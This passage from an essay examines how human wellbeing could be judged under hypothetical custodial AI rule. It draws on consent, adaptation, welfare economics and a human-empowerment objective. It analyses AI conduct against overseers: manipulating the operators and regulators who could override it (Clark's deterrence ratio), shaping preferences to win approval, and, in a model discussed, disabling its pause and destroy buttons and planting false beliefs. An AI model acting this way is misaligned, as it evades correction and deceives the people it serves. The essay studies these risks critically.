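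Changing how someone feels can be acceptable. A woman who takes antidepressants alters her brain to feel better about her life, but she chose to, knows what the drug does and can stop. People under AI rule might have no such choice, knowledge or way to stop. In the forum thread *Living with AGI*, which imagines survivors as "tightly managed pets", one contributor concedes that crude happiness engineering might cause more problems than it solved. A hedonist would share that practical worry but would not object to happiness engineering that worked.

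If people really can revoke their consent, they are not living under custodial AI rule, because they can remove the AI. All the theories can approve of this case, but it is hard to know whether the power to revoke is real. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares this case to independent central banks, which are acceptable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would give people similar control only if they could still use it in practice.

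Clark distinguishes two reasons people might stop intervening. They may trust the AI while keeping both the power to stop it and an accurate view of what it does. Or the AI may have captured the people in charge by degrading their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. An outside observer could not tell the two apart. Under Clark's test, if people could no longer evaluate the AI's conduct, any decline in their willingness to intervene would count as capture, even if the AI had deceived nobody.

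Consent also would not cover people who voted against the AI or were born after the vote, although both groups would have a vote on whether to keep it. And if people came to rely on the AI for food and medicine, revoking consent would do them so much harm that they might never do it even if they wanted to.

### How far disability and prison are a guide

Custodial AI rule would differ from disability and imprisonment in several ways, most of which would make people more likely to report contentment and make those reports less informative.

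Everyone under AI rule would lose their freedom, so nobody would have luckier neighbours to envy, as prisoners and paralysed people do. Families would also stay together, whereas the English prisoners' worst problem was missing somebody. So people would probably be more content than prisoners are, and some of that contentment would reflect better lives. But if nobody lived freely, people might also forget how good a free life can be and rate their own lives more generously as a result, as Ukrainians may have done during the war.

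The loss of freedom under AI rule might be permanent. People seem to adapt better to losses they cannot reverse, as the ostomy patients did, so permanence would probably make people more satisfied. It would also make their contentment harder to check, because they could not show that they preferred to stay by refusing release, as the contented prisoner did.

An AI ruler could shape what people want much more precisely than a prison governor can. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems already help to form the preferences they serve, as when a weekend of video recommendations turns a casual listener into an obsessed fan. A far more capable system could learn what makes each person accept its rule and provide it. It might do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it aimed for high approval. Users today already give better ratings to some conversations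 that may weaken their judgement. This difference, more than any of the others, makes contentment poor evidence of wellbeing.

Studies of disability can use healthy people as a comparison group, but under AI rule no free group would remain. Researchers could compare people only with earlier generations, whose lives would have differed in many other ways. Having no free people to compare themselves with might make people slightly more content, but it would mainly affect researchers, who could no longer tell whether an average wellbeing score of 8 was high or low for human beings.

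People under a protective AI might have none of the pain, poverty or violence that often come with disability and prison, and might also be free of cancer and war. This difference also favours taking their contentment at face value, because much of it would then come from improvements in their lives rather than from adaptation. It would be a mistake to dismiss a high rating merely because the person who gave it had also lost political control.

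### Induced preferences in welfare economics

Economists usually treat people's preferences as given, an assumption that fails if the system supplying people's wants also produces them. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines what this does to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that under ideal conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier writes a person's welfare as

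W(x, r, s)

where x is what the person consumes, r is their rights to make their own choices, and s is the institutions they live under. Two people with the same food, housing and entertainment can therefore have different levels of welfare if only one of them can refuse what the AI offers. Perrier holds that satisfying an induced preference is not worth as much to a person as satisfying one they formed themselves. For an AI that acts on someone's behalf, the formula D = U − W measures the gap between the AI's objective, U, and that person's welfare.

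With these changes, a version of the theorem still holds, but only for comparisons between outcomes under the same institutions and protected rights. An economy under custodial AI rule could therefore be efficient in this sense even if everyone would be better off under different institutions. The theorem also doesn't determine how much rights should count relative to consumption, which is what hedonists and capability theorists disagree about.

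Custodial AI rule would be bad under the theory in Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which holds that something has value to the extent that it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. People need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the freedom to revise their aims, and a part in governing the systems that structure their choices. More comfort cannot make up for falling below a minimum in any one of these areas. Ruan deliberately gives no equations, arguing that people should settle the moral choices first, so the theory can't yet be used to calculate how bad custodial rule would be.

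### The price of capturing the overseers

The choice of welfare theory could also affect whether humans keep control. Clark considers an AI that wants humans to fare well, is certain of its goal, and sees no benefit in letting humans correct it. Such an AI would never exterminate the people it wants to help, but it could manipulate the operators and regulators who can override it, to reduce the risk they pose to its plans.

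Whether the welfare goal itself discourages this depends on who is harmed. For a hedonist, manipulation that feels fine harms nobody. On some informed-desire theories it harms only the people whose judgement the AI has distorted, and they are a tiny part of humanity. Clark finds that in this second case, under simplifying assumptions, the harm deters the AI only if

(people who can override the AI) / (people whose welfare counts) ≥ N

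where N is the share of its goal that the AI would gain by manipulating them. If 10,000 overseers acted for 8 billion people, the left side would be 1 in 800,000, and the harm would not deter the AI from pursuing any larger gain.

The result changes if living under unaccountable rule harms everyone, as it does according to Nussbaum's list. The total harm then grows with the population, so manipulating the overseers is no longer a small harm just because there are few of them.

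The calculation depends on Clark's assumption, made without evidence, that the most the AI could achieve equals humanity's total welfare. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure of its goal or expects humans to catch its mistakes, because such an AI has a reason to keep its overseers well informed. Clark accepts that people dispute how many AI systems will have settled goals.

### An objective that preserves human power

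Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI should aim directly at human power instead of human satisfaction. For each goal *g* that a person might conceivably have, the AI estimates C(g), the chance that they would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power.

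Suppose the resident of the closed institution might want to stay, go to the coast, return to college or move abroad. If she could do any of these for sure and without delay, she would have log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the door locked, she can only stay, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the staff would grant each of the other three requests half the time, she would have log₂ (1 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.8 bits.

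The formula counts goals she might have rather than her actual goals, so whether she wants to leave does not affect her score. An AI could not raise the score by making her content to stay, and the score would still reflect her loss if she adapted. Heitzig and Potham then combine everyone's power, giving the most weight to the people with the least, so it is hard to offset the loss of one person's last choice by giving others more power.

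The formula's main weak point is the list of goals. If designers give the AI 1,024 possible goals for each person, and only one of them is to live without AI rule, losing that one lowers a person's power only from 10 bits to 9.9986. If the designers instead start with 512 everyday goals and count each one twice, once with AI rule and once without it, losing the option to end AI rule halves the number of goals and lowers the person's power by a full bit. The mathematics does not determine which list is right. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world.

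A second problem is that this objective could itself produce a ruler that humans can't remove. In one of the paper's simple models, people can press one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it. The AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If people depend on it heavily enough, it disables the pause button as well. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help them achieve more. They are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it.

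### What a welfare measure would need

A satisfaction survey alone could not show whether people under AI rule were well off. A better measure would need at least four other kinds of evidence, and each could fail.

The first is a survey taken while humans were still in charge. It would have to cover people's moods and satisfaction, what they valued, and how much comfort or lifespan they would give up to keep political control. Researchers could also ask people to rate fictional lives, to check later whether they had started using the rating scale differently. People could state in advance which changes in their own values they would regard as damage.

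A record of what people valued before AI rule would be useful for only one lifetime, because people born later would have no earlier values of their own to compare with their current ones. The AI might also control the archive, so copies would need to be kept in forms and places that it could not secretly edit. It also isn't obvious that people born a century later should be held to their great-grandparents' values.

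Measuring what people are able to do, and whether they can leave, would help researchers assess the wellbeing of later generations. The existing questionnaires leave out political control, so researchers would need to add factual questions, such as whether a majority could replace the AI and whether it has ever carried out an instruction it had advised against. The most informative arrangement would be a region governed by humans that anyone could join and later leave. If more people wanted to go than there was room for, choosing them by lottery would create a comparison group of free people, which universal AI rule would otherwise eliminate.

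But people may have a right to leave that they can't use in practice. Their staying would also mean little if the free region was poor and dangerous, and the AI could keep it that way just by withholding help. A contented population that never left might be genuinely satisfied, or it might be like the prisoner whose parole board offered him nothing to go to. Even a prosperous free region would exist only as long as the AI allowed it, so Sparrow would presumably not call its people free.

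The surveyors would have to be independent of the ruler. Even list experiments would give people little reassurance if the AI ran the communications network. Clark's ratio suggests another danger, since a few hundred surveyors would be even easier to manipulate than a few thousand regulators. Having thousands of ordinary people interview each other in person would make manipulation harder, but it would somewhat lower the quality of the survey. Surveyors could use a rival AI to check the results, but they would then have to decide whether to trust the rival.

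The last requirement is a test of informed endorsement. Interviewers could explain how the AI had influenced people's preferences, then ask whether they still held them. This is close to Colburn's test for covert influence. Interviewers could also have people spend some months away from the AI before answering. Kanwal and Tran suggest criteria for judging whether a change in someone's values is acceptable. The change should be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, involve no manipulation, have the person's endorsement on reflection, and leave them more able to cope with an uncertain future.

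Kanwal and Tran also note that any such test has a weakness, because asking people about their preferences helps to create them. In a classic experiment, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the odds were the same. Whoever described life without the AI could probably get either answer by choosing the wording. People would also judge the description by standards they had learned under the AI. If the alternatives were beyond human understanding, as Conitzer fears, nobody could be properly informed about them.

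Ruan would report each kind of evidence separately and set minimums that gains elsewhere could not offset. If researchers instead averaged the evidence into a single number, an AI could make up for people's lost control by giving them more comfort. But people would have to choose the minimums, and if they did so after decades under the AI, their standards might have adapted too.
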